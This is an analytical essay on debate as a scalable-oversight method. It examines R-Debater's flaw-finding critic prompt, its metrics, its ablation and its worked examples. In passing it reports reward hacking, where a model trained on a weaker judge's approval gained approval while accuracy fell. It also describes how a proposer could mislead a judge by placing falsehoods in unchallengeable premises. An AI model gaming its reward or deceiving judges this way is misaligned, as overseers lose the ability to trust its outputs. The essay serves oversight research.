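# Using language models to find logical flaws in an opponent's argument: the prompt format and its limits

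## Background: the critic's task in a debate between models

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more, or reason better, than whoever has to check their work. Two models argue over the answer to a question, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, decides which of them to believe. The critic is the model that reads the other's argument and tells the judge what is wrong with it. The other model is called the opponent, or the proposer if it also supplied the disputed answer. R-Debater, a debate system that Li and colleagues published in December 2025, instructs its critic to write out the opponent's argument as a chain of claims, then list the contradictions, unsupported assumptions, circular steps and other logical flaws in it.

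### Why a judge might need a critic

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes scalable oversight as the problem of supervising AI systems more intelligent than humans. This is difficult because current training methods rely on people to rate a model's outputs, and push the model towards outputs that rate well. If the raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, the model learns to sound truthful, whether or not it is (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*). Replacing the human rater with a model does not remove the problem. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with only a weaker model's approval as the reward. Approval went up while the share of correct answers went down.

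*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by how much help the supervisor needs. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling an image. A person cannot perform others, such as a robot's backflip, but can recognise when they go well. A third kind of task produces answers whose flaws are too subtle for a person to see unaided. A second system could point out the flaws, but its criticism might be mistaken in a way the person cannot detect. Someone therefore has to be able to answer the criticism, and someone else has to be able to respond to that answer. In a debate, this exchange continues until the person can decide.

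### The debate proposal of 2018

The simplest version of debate is a zero-sum game between two agents. Both see a question and each states an answer, then they take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner. The agents may give the same answer, since neither is required to defend a false one. But experimenters usually assign one agent the right answer and the other a wrong one, so that they can count how often the judge picks the right answer.

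In the paper's example, two agents, Alice and Bob, debate where a traveller should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska. Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer, so he is ahead. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. After each statement, the judge has a decent reason to side with the last speaker but could be wrong to stop there. The debate stays short because the agents follow a single line of objections instead of listing everything relevant to the two destinations.

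The scheme rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question to settle case by case, but they give reasons for hope. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below a million, and her figure is wrong. The judge cannot count them. Bob asks her for the count in each half of the range. At least one must be wrong too, so he picks a wrong one and asks her to split that half again. After about twenty splits, they disagree only about whether one particular number is prime, which the judge can check.

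A little notation shows what Bob contributes. Let H(q, x, y) = 1 mean that the judge sides with Alice on question q after reading her argument x and Bob's reply y. Alice can be sure of winning only if

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

that is, if some argument of hers survives every possible reply. Take Bob away and the condition becomes ∃x H(q, x) = 1, which any argument that fools the judge will satisfy. Longer debates add more alternations of the same kind. In the language of complexity theory, a fast judge who reads unopposed answers can handle the class NP, problems whose solutions come with a quickly checkable proof. The same judge watching a debate between perfect players can handle PSPACE, which covers everything a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes, and which theorists believe to be much larger. Irving and colleagues offer this only as an analogy. A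 real critic does not search every y. It finds the replies it happens to find.

"AI Safety via Debate" reports an experiment with images of handwritten digits. Two programs each named a digit and took turns revealing pixels to a judge that saw nothing else of the image. The judge was right on 88.9% of images when the programs chose six pixels, and on 59.4% when six pixels were chosen at random. The programs could choose misleading pixels but could not show a false one, whereas a critic that writes prose can report a flaw that does not exist.

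For a language model told to find flaws, the 2018 claim assumes that the critic can point to the flaw and that the judge can recognise it as one. Either assumption can fail on its own. Irving and colleagues had several worries about the judge. People tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, which psychologists call belief bias. Some disputes also depend on material the judge has never studied, such as a lemma deep in a proof thousands of pages long, and the agents would have to reduce the dispute to an inference that the judge could check without knowing the terms.

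*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) adds an objection to the word "lie". A liar believes the claim is false, whereas a model can defend a false answer it believes. Oversight depends on the broader claim that a false answer is easier to attack than to defend, whatever the proposer believes. Experiments have not settled whether this is true. In those by Carro and colleagues, debate made human judges more accurate, but weaker model judges showed no comparable gain in most settings.

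### Consultancy, single critiques and multi-agent debate

Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a baseline for testing whether an opposing debater helps the judge. The judge talks with a single expert, the consultant, who argues for the right answer half the time and for the wrong one the other half. The judge may ask questions, but no critic replies to the consultant. The consultant gets twice the length allowance of a single debater, so the judge sees as much argument per round as in a debate. Michael and colleagues meant this as a worst case of training on human feedback. A consultant with the wrong answer tries to mislead the judge from the start, whereas an ordinary model might drift into misleading people because training rewards it.

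The form of debate closest to a flaw-finding prompt involves only one answer. In experiments by Kenton and colleagues, one player solves a mathematics problem, another reads the solution and writes a critique, and a weaker model reads both and decides whether the solver wins. In some runs the solver also gets a rebuttal. The critic's task is simpler because it has no answer of its own to defend, but this also removes one check on the critic, since the solver cannot attack the critic's answer in return.

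A much larger literature uses "debate" differently. In "multi-agent debate", several models propose answers, read one another's reasoning and revise over a few rounds, usually to improve the group's own answer. Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, reviewed 141 studies of it and found no widely accepted definition. Some versions aim for a common answer, others do not require consensus, and some have a judge. Voting is the usual way to decide the outcome. The survey's criteria exclude one-directional feedback without discussion, so they would exclude a lone critique given to a judge.

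*Debate or Vote* (2025) tracked seven-billion-parameter models over five rounds of discussion. Their average accuracy fell from 49% to 40% on a formal logic test and rose by about one point on a common-sense test. These figures measure how peers influence each other. They don't show whether a weaker judge who takes no part in the discussion would decide better after reading a critique.

### Arguments and what can be wrong with them

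An argument is a set of statements made up of premises and the conclusion they are meant to support. In a deductive argument, the premises are meant to guarantee the conclusion, while in an inductive argument they are meant only to make it more likely. Many of the arguments that people and models make outside mathematics are inductive.

A deductive argument is valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are in fact true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* has a convenient pair of examples:

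- Every toaster is made of gold, and anything made of gold is a time-travel device. So every toaster is a time-travel device.
- Every pope lives at the Vatican, and so does John Paul II. So John Paul II is a pope.

The toaster argument is valid but unsound. Each step follows, and a critic who looked only for bad steps would find nothing to report; the trouble is in the premises. The pope argument is invalid, because a gardener could live at the Vatican too. Yet its conclusion was true when the example was current. (Readers who go on to the technical literature should know that "soundness" has another meaning there. For Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, it is a limit on the probability that a checking procedure accepts a false claim.)

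Checking only for validity would miss most of the flaws on a critic's list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives a working definition of a fallacy as an argument that seems better than it is. A formal fallacy shows in the argument's structure, but an informal one usually doesn't, because it depends on what the statements mean and what the argument is for. The clearest case is circular reasoning, which is valid because a statement follows from itself, but gives nobody a reason to believe the conclusion.

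In 1878 the logician Alfred Sidgwick proposed checking arguments against a list of fallacies and accepting those in which none were found. He thought this was more practical in daily life than comparing arguments with the standards of formal logic. The flaw-finding prompt is based on a similar assumption.

An argument's outline does not always show whether the reasoning is good. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* notes, a chain of "this often leads to that" may be a slippery slope or a fair forecast, depending on how probable each step is. The philosopher Gerald Massey pointed out in 1981 that although showing that an argument has a valid form proves it valid, showing that it has an invalid form does not prove it invalid, because valid arguments have invalid forms too. For example, "Elizabeth owns a Honda or a Saturn; she does not own a Honda; so she owns a Saturn" is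 valid, but with a single letter for each statement it becomes "P; Q; therefore R", which is an invalid form. A critic that outlines an argument too coarsely may therefore see a missing link where there is none.

### A flawed argument can have a true conclusion

Suppose a critic reads the pope argument and correctly reports that living at the Vatican does not make a man a pope. A judge who infers that John Paul II was not a pope is making a common mistake, which logicians call the fallacy fallacy. The refutation only removes the argument's support for its conclusion, so if the judge has learned nothing else, they should return to whatever there was reason to believe before hearing the argument.

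Irving and colleagues argue that debate can reach the truth by looking for flaws because the players are strong. In their game, a player can win by refuting just one of the opponent's arguments, and a player who abandons an argument for a new one loses. This rule would be unreasonable in ordinary conversation, but it makes sense if each player has already chosen the best argument available, because the failure of the best argument is evidence that no good one exists. How reliably we can infer "this answer is wrong" from "this argument is flawed" therefore depends on how strong the proposer is. A model that reaches the right answer but explains it badly will lose under this rule, which is fair only if the judge's job is to grade explanations.

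Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, have the judge rule on whether the final answer is correct, not on the reasoning. Under this rule, a judge who receives a flaw report has to ask whether the flaw is load-bearing, meaning that the conclusion loses its support without the faulty claim or step. A wrong date in an aside, for example, may be a real flaw but have no effect on the conclusion. If the flaw is load-bearing, the judge still has to ask whether the answer has other support.

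### Counting a critic's hits and errors

Three rates describe how reliable a critic is. Suppose a critic reads 100 arguments, of which 20 contain one real flaw each and 80 are sound, and reports at most one flaw per argument. Suppose also that any flaw it reports in a flawed argument is the real one.

| | Critic reports a flaw | Critic reports nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed arguments | 16 | 4 | 20 |
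| Sound arguments | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

Recall is the share of real flaws that the critic reports, here 16 of 20, or 80%. Precision is the share of its reports that are correct, here 16 of 24, or 67%. The false alarm rate is the share of sound arguments that receive a report, here 8 of 80, or 10%. Many everyday arguments are not deductive, so when researchers apply the false alarm rate to them, "sound" has to mean "free of real flaws".

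None of these figures is enough on its own. A critic that finds fault with every argument has perfect recall but a false alarm rate of 100%. Precision also depends on how common flaws are. If 10 of 100 arguments are flawed, a critic with 80% recall and a 10% false alarm rate will make 8 correct reports and 9 false ones, for a precision of 47%. If half the arguments are flawed, the same critic's precision is 89%. Precision measured on a test set like the second is a poor guide to how a critic will perform on mostly sound arguments.

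The judge's errors need a separate count because the judge decides whether a conclusion is true, while the critic looks for flaws in the argument. Suppose that 4 of the 16 arguments in the table with correctly reported flaws have true conclusions anyway. The 8 sound arguments that drew false alarms also have true conclusions, if "sound" means valid with true premises. A judge who rejects the conclusion of every argument the critic faults will make 24 rejections, and 12 of them will be wrong, although two thirds of the critic's reports were right.

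## The prompt, line by line

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *R-Debater*, built a system that writes speeches for competitive debates. Before each speech, a component called the Logic & Summarization Agent goes through everything the opposing side has said and looks for weak points. It runs three prompts in a row. Two of them turn the opponent's speeches into a reasoning chain, and the third is the flaw-finding prompt. Li and colleagues write this last step as

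L = f_logic(τ_opp),

where τ_opp is the reasoning chain and L is the list of flaw reports. Despite the notation, f_logic is only a language model following a few lines of instructions, with no theorem prover behind it.

Li and colleagues printed those instructions in the main text and again, with changes, in Appendix D.

| Line | Main text | Appendix D |
|---|---|---|
| Role | "Logic Critic / Verifier" | The same |
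| Input | A reasoning chain | A reasoning chain, introduced as the opponent's |
| Task | Find flaws and write them as "control signals" | Find "all" flaws and describe each one |
| Flaws named | Contradictions, unsupported assumptions, circular reasoning, overgeneralisation | The same four, plus temporal mismatches and missing links |
| Length | One to three sentences per flaw | The same |
| Citation | Refer to the relevant claims | Refer to the relevant "predicates or claims" |
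| Evidence | Add no new evidence | Do not "counterargue" with new evidence |

The appendix introduces its versions as the templates used, so the results probably come from the longer list. In the conference version of May 2026, Li and colleagues named only the four flaws from the main text and moved the prompts to an online repository. They did not test one list against the other.

### The role and the task

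"Logic Critic / Verifier" names two different jobs. A critic looks for faults, while a verifier checks something and may well approve it. The rest of the prompt is written for a critic, since the model lists flaws and never confirms that a step is good.

The word "verifier" probably comes from SymbCoT, the method that inspired this part of R-Debater. In *Faithful Logical Reasoning via Symbolic Chain-of-Thought*, Xu, Fei and colleagues had a model translate each logic problem into logical notation and solve it step by step. Their verifier then checked both the steps and whether the translation matched the original wording. R-Debater's verifier never receives the original wording, so it can check only the steps.

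Xu and colleagues could also measure what their verifier contributed, because their problems had known answers. When they removed it, GPT-4's average accuracy on five sets of problems fell from 79.9% to 77.5%. Most of the loss came from two sets, and the score on another barely changed. A debate about workplace culture has no known answer, so nobody can run the same test on R-Debater's speeches.

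The "control signals" in the task line are pieces of text that steer another model. In R-Debater, the flaw report goes to the model that writes the next speech for the critic's own side, not to a judge. An objection that merely sounds convincing can be useful in a speech, but a judge has to work out whether it is right. When the prompt is used for oversight, the report goes to a judge instead, and several of the prompt's lines are less suited to that use.

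### The reasoning chain as input

Li and colleagues tested R-Debater on ORCHID, a collection of transcripts from Chinese debating tournaments. Each debate has about ten rounds, with speeches of 1,000 to 1,500 characters. An opponent can easily make a claim in an opening speech and contradict it three speeches later. The reasoning chain puts the two claims close together and removes the rhetoric between them, which should make the conflict easier to find.

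The drawback is that the critic receives only the chain. If the rewriting introduced a mistake, the critic will attribute it to the opponent. The critic also doesn't receive its own side's speeches. Suppose both sides have accepted that remote work saves commuting time. The opponent has no reason to defend the point further, but in the chain it looks like an unsupported claim.

The template also leaves out the motion, the question under debate. Ozaki, Nakagawa and colleagues (2025), in *LLM DEBATE OPPONENT*, give some reason to think this matters. They compared ways of generating counter-arguments on 100 debate topics and found that writing the counter-argument in one step consistently beat pipelines of several steps, which they attributed partly to a better grasp of the motion. Their models were writing replies, not flaw reports for a judge, so the result is only a warning about what a pipeline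 can lose between steps.

### The list of flaws

Neither version of the prompt defines the flaws it lists. Roughly, a contradiction is a pair of claims that cannot both be true, and an unsupported assumption is a claim the speaker relies on without giving a reason. Circular reasoning uses its conclusion as a premise. An overgeneralisation draws a broad conclusion from narrow evidence. In a temporal mismatch, the evidence and the conclusion concern different periods. A missing link is a gap between one claim and the next.

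A list like this gives the model specific things to look for. A model told only to find what is wrong with an argument might return comments on its tone or objections to its conclusion. The closing instruction to "only report logical flaws" is also meant to prevent this.

The categories overlap, however. For example, the argument "Lorry traffic over the bridge has doubled, so the bridge will need repairs sooner" doesn't say that lorries wear bridges out. A critic could report this as a missing link between traffic and repairs, or as an unsupported assumption. If it reports both, the judge will count two flaws where there is one small gap, which most people would fill without noticing. Everyday arguments are full of such gaps. Adding "missing links" to the list should help the critic catch steps that really fail, but it also lets the critic object to almost any argument a person would actually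 make.

The critic seems to treat the listed flaws as examples of what to look for. In R-Debater's worked example, on globalisation, none of the six labels the critic produced matches a listed flaw word for word. Treating the flaws as examples is useful if the list is incomplete, but it means a researcher can't count the labels to measure how often each kind of flaw occurs.

### Short reports that cite claims

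One to three sentences is enough to name a flaw, point to the claim and give a reason. Short reports also fit easily into the speechwriter's prompt. But they leave little room to explain whether the opponent's conclusion depends on the flawed reasoning, which is what a judge most needs to know, or why a more charitable reading of the claim also fails.

The length limit applies to each flaw separately, so a critic could return twenty reports of three sentences each and still follow the instructions. The appendix's request for "all" flaws encourages this. A judge with limited time might benefit more from a cap on the number of reports than from a cap on their length.

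The instruction to cite claims improves accuracy more than any other line in the prompt. It makes the model's objections easier to check: a reader can check "The claim that the policy is popular rests on the claim that most people like it" in a few seconds, while "This argument is circular" is hard to check. Requiring the model to name the claims involved also makes it less likely to give a stock complaint.

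But these citations refer only to the reasoning chain. If the chain contains a claim that the opponent never made, the critic can still cite it correctly and attack it. The appendix version instructs the critic to refer to "predicates or claims", but its template passes on only the prose chain. The predicates are short symbolic statements from the first of the three steps, so the critic would have to cite statements it has not received.

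### The ban on new evidence

Li and colleagues do not explain why they forbid the critic to bring in evidence, but the system's design suggests a reason. R-Debater gets its evidence from another component, the Keyword Extraction Agent, which picks keywords from the debate and uses them to search a database built from 1,000 earlier debates. The critic has no database, so any fact it added would come from the model's memory and might be invented.

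The ban would also help a judge, who could check the report by rereading the argument, without having to verify any new statistics.

Under the ban, the critic cannot refute a false premise. Refuting the argument about golden toasters, for example, requires knowing something about toasters, so the most the critic can do is call its premises unsupported. It could make the same complaint about a speaker who mentions, without a source, that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain, so the judge receives the same report about a false premise and a true one.

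If the opponent attributes a false figure to an invented survey, the claim no longer even looks unsupported, and a critic that follows its instructions may have nothing to report. A proposer trying to mislead a judge could put all of its falsehoods into the premises and reason from them without error. This is a serious gap in a tool for oversight, and a better list of logical flaws would not close it, so some other component has to check the facts.

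The ban may also get in the way of logical criticism. The quickest way to refute the pope argument is to imagine a gardener who lives at the Vatican. It doesn't matter whether the gardener exists, so he isn't evidence in the usual sense. But the argument doesn't mention him, so a model that takes "Do not add new evidence" literally may leave him out and only assert that the step fails. The appendix wording, which forbids only counterarguing with new evidence, leaves more room for such counterexamples. A clearer instruction would allow hypothetical cases and forbid new factual claims.

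### From flaw report to rebuttal

Once the critic has finished, another model writes the speech. Li and colleagues express the first draft as

ũ⁽⁰⁾ = M(H, L, E, S, s),

where H is the debate so far, L is the list of flaw reports, E is a set of retrieved speeches, S is a set of argument patterns that those speeches used well, and s is the side to defend. A further model then checks whether the draft keeps to its side, is relevant and uses the patterns properly. If the draft fails, it goes back for revision. None of these checks covers whether the flaw reports were correct, or whether the speechwriter used them.

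In the paper's case study, the motion was whether society should encourage Generation Z to "rectify" workplace culture. The opponent argued that corporate culture keeps organisations stable and that young workers' questioning "will only cause internal disorder". The opponent added that authority and discipline guarantee efficiency, and that a few isolated incidents don't justify overturning the whole system.

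In the paper's text, the critic's report reads "False dichotomy: (Questioning → Disorder) is invalid." A false dichotomy presents two options as if there were no others, but the arrow here stands for a causal claim, that questioning leads to disorder. The speaker gives no reason for this claim, and "only" makes it far too sweeping, so "unsupported assumption" or "overgeneralisation" would have fitted, and both are on the list. "Invalid" is also the wrong word, since it applies to inferences and not to causal claims.

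The label "false dichotomy" could apply to a different step from the one the report cites. The opponent talks as if society had to choose between leaving the system alone and overturning it, and doesn't mention gradual reform.

A table in the same paper gives a different wording of the same report. In this version, the critic objects that the opponent "conflates constructive questioning with destructive disorder", which is much clearer. The critic also says the opponent assumes "all systemic challenges stem from isolated incidents". The opponent did suggest that the case for change rests on a few incidents, but the critic added the word "all".

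The speechwriter followed the clearer wording. Its rebuttal begins, "Constructive questioning drives organizational adaptation, not disorder", then claims that many successful companies have used employee feedback to improve culture and efficiency. The retrieved material included the case of Meituan, a Chinese technology company with employee feedback programmes. One good example is enough to refute the claim that questioning causes only disorder, but not to show that questioning generally helps, so the rebuttal overgeneralises in the opposite direction.

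Retrieval runs alongside the critic and takes its keywords from the debate itself, so the Meituan case was not retrieved to answer this flaw. The case and the critic's report appear together only in the speechwriter's prompt.

The wrong label did little harm here because the speechwriter needed only a point to attack, and this was a good one. But a careful judge told to look for a false dichotomy between questioning and disorder would not find one, and might then dismiss an objection that was basically fair.

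Li and colleagues contrast this rebuttal with a speech from "Naive RAG", a simpler system that pastes retrieved passages into the prompt. They fault the speech for not engaging with the opponent's reasoning. But the speech argued against the motion, on the same side as the quoted opponent, so there was no reason for it to attack that passage. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether flaw reports lead to better rebuttals.

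### What the ablation measured

Li and colleagues ran an ablation, which removes one part of a system to see how much worse the rest performs. They used gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to write the next speech in a debate, and scored the results with InspireScore, where higher is better and 1 is the maximum. "Subjective" covers qualities such as clarity and emotional appeal.

| Version of R-Debater | Subjective | Logic | Fact | Overall |
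|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.841 | 0.954 | 0.700 | 0.831 |
| Without the Optimization Module | 0.773 | 0.917 | 0.640 | 0.776 |
| Without the Logic & Summarization Agent | 0.735 | 0.875 | 0.672 | 0.761 |
| Without the argumentation schemes | 0.371 | 0.683 | 0.531 | 0.528 |

Removing the agent that contains the flaw prompt lowered the overall score by 0.070 and the logic score by 0.079. Li and colleagues write that logic declined the most, but in their own figures the subjective score fell more, by 0.106. On this evidence, the agent improved the speeches' appeal at least as much as their reasoning.

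Argumentation schemes are common patterns of argument, such as appeals to expert opinion or to bad consequences. R-Debater labels the speeches in its database with seven of them. Without the schemes, its logic score fell to 0.683, even though the critic was still running. I would not conclude from this that the schemes matter more than three times as much as the critic. In the paper's main experiment, larger models given a plain prompt, with no critic, database or schemes, scored between 0.877 and 0.971 on logic. The version without schemes scored so far below them that it may have stopped working properly, although there is no plain gpt-4o-mini score to compare it with.

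Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) designed the logic score in *InspireDebate* to assess a debater's own reasoning, so it also doesn't measure the accuracy of the flaw reports. A model translates the speech into logical notation, and a model then decides whether each conclusion follows from the premises. The score is the share of conclusions that do. A speech could get full marks while attacking a flaw that the opponent never committed.

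The test is also lenient. Wang and colleagues give the example of an argument that schools should ban junk food because it harms pupils' health and schools have a duty to promote their well-being. In translating this, the model added a premise that the speaker had not stated, that anything that causes health problems should be banned. The conclusion then followed, and the argument passed. The model had filled a gap that a flaw-finding critic is supposed to report. When three experienced debaters rated a set of debates, the logic score correlated with their judgements at only 0.341, compared with 0.643 for InspireScore as a whole.

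Removing the agent in the ablation shows roughly how much its flaw reports help the speechwriter, since they are all the speechwriter receives from it, according to the formula for the first draft. But the ablation doesn't show that the reports have to be correct. Plausible but mistaken objections might have produced the same gain by giving the speech something to attack. Giving the speechwriter deliberately mistaken reports would test this. The ablation also can't separate the effect of the flaw prompt from that of the rewriting that precedes it, so it would help to run the prompt on the opponent's original speeches.

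Li and colleagues compared two of their other components with human experts. One labels argumentation schemes, and its labels matched the experts' fairly well (a Cohen's kappa of 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). The other grades how well a speech uses the schemes, and its grades had a correlation of 0.64 with the experts'. The team never asked experts to mark the flaw reports as right or wrong, so the critic's precision, recall and false alarm rate are unknown.

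Twenty members of a university debating association read finished speeches from four systems and chose the best. They picked R-Debater's speech 76.32% of the time, compared with 15.79% for Agent4Debate (a rival system of cooperating models), 7.89% for a plain language model and 0% for Naive RAG. The paper's introduction calls these "pairwise comparisons", but the raters chose among four speeches. Chance would therefore give each system 25% rather than 50%, which makes the result more impressive. The sample may be small, because the percentages fit 29, 6 and 3 choices out of 38, or some multiple of those numbers.

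This is decent evidence that R-Debater writes speeches that debaters prefer. The critic's contribution is unclear because the raters compared whole systems and did not see the flaw reports. They also judged the quality of speeches on contested motions, whereas a judge in an oversight debate has to decide which answer is true. A more persuasive speech could make that decision better or worse.

### What the prompt leaves out

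The prompt has no line that allows the critic to report no flaws. An instruction to identify all the flaws in a chain suggests that there are some, so a model given a sound argument must go against that suggestion to respond correctly. The omission is strange because Li and colleagues' prompt for labelling argumentation schemes tells the model to return an empty result if it finds none. Such a line is needed here too, since Singh (2026) reports that models built to detect fallacies frequently flag valid reasoning.

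The critic also doesn't have to rank the flaws it reports. The list can give a slip in an aside as much space as an error that defeats the central step. In the 2018 debate game, the debater had to choose the most damaging point. An unranked list leaves that choice to the reader, and a reader who is a weaker judge of arguments than a speechwriter may choose badly.

The critic's reports don't include a confidence level either, so a plain contradiction and a vague suspicion look alike. If each report came with a reasonably accurate probability, a judge could ignore reports below a threshold, which would reduce false alarms but miss more flaws. Even a coarse scale might help. In the logic test that Wang and colleagues designed, the model can mark a conclusion "unknown" if the premises don't settle it, but R-Debater's critic has no such option.

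To fill these gaps, a report on the Generation Z speech might say that the speaker predicts disorder without giving any reason to expect it. It might add that the point about stability depends on this prediction, while the separate point about efficiency does not, and that the critic is confident the support is missing but has no view on whether the prediction is true. A judge could use such a report, which would take a little more than three sentences.

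The report should also quote the opponent. Quoting "will only cause internal disorder" would let a judge see at once that the speaker made the claim and how strongly they put it. The prompt would need to include the original speech as well as an instruction to quote it, because the critic is given only the reasoning chain and would otherwise quote that rewrite.

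## Rebuilding the opponent's argument before criticising it

The chain that R-Debater's critic reads is the work of two earlier prompts. The first tells a model to act as a "Symbolic Translator" and turn each of the opponent's speeches into predicates. A predicate names a relation and the things it holds between, so Cause(A, B) means that A causes B, and Supports(A, B) means that A is a reason to believe B. The second prompt has a model write up the predicates as a connected account of the opponent's reasoning. Li and colleagues express the two steps as

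P_opp = f_pred(u₁) ∪ … ∪ f_pred(uₜ), τ_opp = f_infer(P_opp),

where u₁ to uₜ are the opponent's speeches. The translator takes the speeches one at a time, the system pools the results, and the chain τ_opp depends on the pool alone.

Under the first prompt, the model has to extract central claims, causal and temporal relations, and figures, and leave out rhetoric. Under the second, it has to put the predicates in a logical order, mark where claims support each other or conflict, stay neutral and add no evidence. Marking conflicts overlaps with the critic's job, so a contradiction may reach the critic already labelled. If the model removes the contradiction while writing a "coherent" narrative, it may not reach the critic.

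### Logical notation without a theorem prover

R-Debater's notation imitates first-order logic, which has fixed rules for what follows from what. In SymbCoT, Xu and colleagues translate "If a cartoon character is yellow, it is from the Simpsons" as

∀x (Yellow(x) → Simpsons(x)).

Given Yellow(ben), a program can derive Simpsons(ben) without knowing anything about cartoons.

R-Debater's predicates don't allow derivations like this because they include no general rules. Nothing connects Disrupts(Pandemic, Globalization) to the conclusion that globalisation is slowing. Some predicates are also not well formed. In Emphasizes(AmericanJobsPlan, DomesticSupplyChains & BuyAmerican), the "&" joins two names, whereas in logic it joins two statements. Li and colleagues acknowledge this, calling the predicates "pseudo-first-order" and saying the system works without "explicit theorem proving". Language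 models write and read the predicates, and can misread them just as they can misread prose.

Some systems do run a solver. In *Logic-LM* (2023), a model translates a problem into symbols and a deterministic program works out the answer, which guarantees the reasoning as long as the translation is correct. *VeriCoT* applies a similar check to each step of a model's own reasoning. But a solver processes only the symbols. *LOGICPO* (2025) points out that logic engines can catch errors of syntax and logic, but that errors of meaning are harder to detect, especially when a wrong translation happens to produce the right answer.

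Adding a solver to R-Debater might not help much. Wang, Seggoju and Paschke found that on standard logic benchmarks, a solver improved the results of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 by less than 2% over ordinary step-by-step reasoning. Those problems are written to translate cleanly into formal logic, whereas most of the difficulty with a debate speech is in the translation.

Xu and colleagues also worked without a solver, but they kept every original sentence next to its translation in all the later steps, reasoning that symbols often lose implicit intentions and context. R-Debater borrowed the translation but did not keep the original sentences alongside it.

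### The globalisation example

Li and colleagues printed one complete run of the three prompts. The motion asks whether globalisation has accelerated or slowed in the post-pandemic era, and the opponent argues in two speeches that it has slowed. The translator turned about 340 words of speech into a chain of 23 predicates, about 230 words long. The critic found six flaws in the chain.

None of the 23 predicates uses Cause, Supports or Contrast, although the prompt suggests all three. The list records what the opponent claimed, but very little about which claims were meant to support which others. At one point the speaker says the other side's example of China "actually supports our view", but the translator wrote Notes(ChinaTrade, GrewUnderGoodControl). Yet the chain is full of phrases like "as evidenced by" and "hence", which the model cannot have taken from the predicates.

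The model was probably given the original speeches. The opponent mentioned that countries had seized masks during the pandemic, and said that public distrust makes people less willing to cooperate internationally. Both points appear in the chain but not in the predicates. A model might have produced the point about distrust without the speeches, but it is very unlikely to have produced the one about masks. Perhaps the three prompts ran in one conversation, or someone edited the example by hand; Li and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. If the system normally works from predicates alone, as the formula implies, its chains are probably less faithful than this one.

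Even so, the chain departs from the speeches in several places.

| Point | Speech | Predicates | Chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic activity | The outbreak "nearly halted" it | NearlyHalts(Pandemic, GlobalEconomicInteractions) | "halted interactions" |
| Public distrust | A separate point, introduced with "Moreover" | Increases(PublicDistrust, Pandemic) | Seems to result from supply-chain fragility |
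| China's trade | Grew because China controlled the pandemic; trade fell where control failed | One predicate for China, one for the UK, Europe and India | An exception that the opponent concedes |
| Digital supply chains | "still in their infancy", with no long-term evidence that they can reverse the slowdown | EarlyStage & InsufficientEvidenceLongTermReversal | "nascent", with the same lack of evidence |

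The predicates included the word "nearly", but the prose rebuilt from them left it out. A critic could then report a contradiction between halted trade and China's growing trade, which would be unfair to a speaker whose original claim allowed for both. R-Debater's critic did not report one, so the error did no harm here.

The change to public distrust was also harmless, but it makes the opponent look foolish, since fragile supply chains are an odd reason to blame China for a pandemic. The predicate may have contributed to the change, because Disrupts(Pandemic, Globalization) puts the cause first, and on that pattern Increases(PublicDistrust, Pandemic) would mean that distrust made the pandemic worse. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026), which examines how models translate arguments into the proof language Lean, lists swapped predicate arguments like these as a translation error.

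The treatment of China is the most serious distortion. The speaker argued that the pandemic held trade back, because trade grew where governments controlled the pandemic and fell where they failed. The chain leaves out the countries where control failed and introduces China with "Even if some economies", as though the speaker were admitting an awkward fact.

The critic's second report criticises the argument for not examining differences between regions, and gives China's trade growth as an example. The opponent had examined them, but the chain left out half of the comparison. The report also raises the possibility that digital trade might offset the decline, although the opponent had addressed this and the chain covers it. The omission from the chain therefore explains only part of this false alarm.

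The cut also hid what may be the weakest point in the opponent's case. Earlier in the debate, the other side had defined the post-pandemic era as the period when the pandemic has largely subsided. If trade recovers wherever the pandemic is under control, it should recover generally in that period, which is the opposite of what the opponent wants to show. The critic missed this because it needed the full comparison, the motion and the definition, but had only part of the comparison.

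In the sixth report, the critic introduced an error of its own. The report states that the opponent assumed the growth of e-commerce and the adoption of digital supply chains were both temporary. This is right about e-commerce, because the opponent claimed without evidence that the pandemic had boosted it only temporarily. But the opponent said digital supply chains were at an early stage, which does not mean they are temporary. The predicates and the chain both recorded this correctly, so a perfect reconstruction would not have prevented the mistake.

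In the third report, the critic objects to the step from public distrust to less international cooperation. The speaker had claimed only that distrust reduces the *willingness* to cooperate, but the objection is basically fair, since a poll about blame doesn't show that governments will act differently. The chain already included the claim that distrust "purportedly" reduces willingness, and the doubt in that word may have led the critic to this step.

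The remaining three reports are reasonable. According to the critic, the opponent treats a short-term shock as a long-term trend, takes reshoring in a few critical industries as a sign of general retreat, and infers a slowdown from trade being below its 2019 level. The last objection is good because trade can be below its 2019 level and still be rising fast.

On this reading, four of the six reports are fair, one is half right and one is mostly wrong. That is a respectable result, but Li and colleagues presumably chose the example, so it is weak evidence of how often the critic errs.

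### Flaws that reconstruction adds or repairs

A critic that reads only the chain can attack a flaw that the opponent never committed, as in the complaint about regional differences. It can also miss a flaw because the reconstruction repaired it. Suppose a speaker makes the pope argument, inferring that John Paul II is a pope because he lives at the Vatican. A model reconstructing this argument might add the premise that only popes live at the Vatican. This makes the chain valid, but it turns the bad step into a false premise that the speaker never stated. The critic can't refute that premise because of the ban on new evidence.

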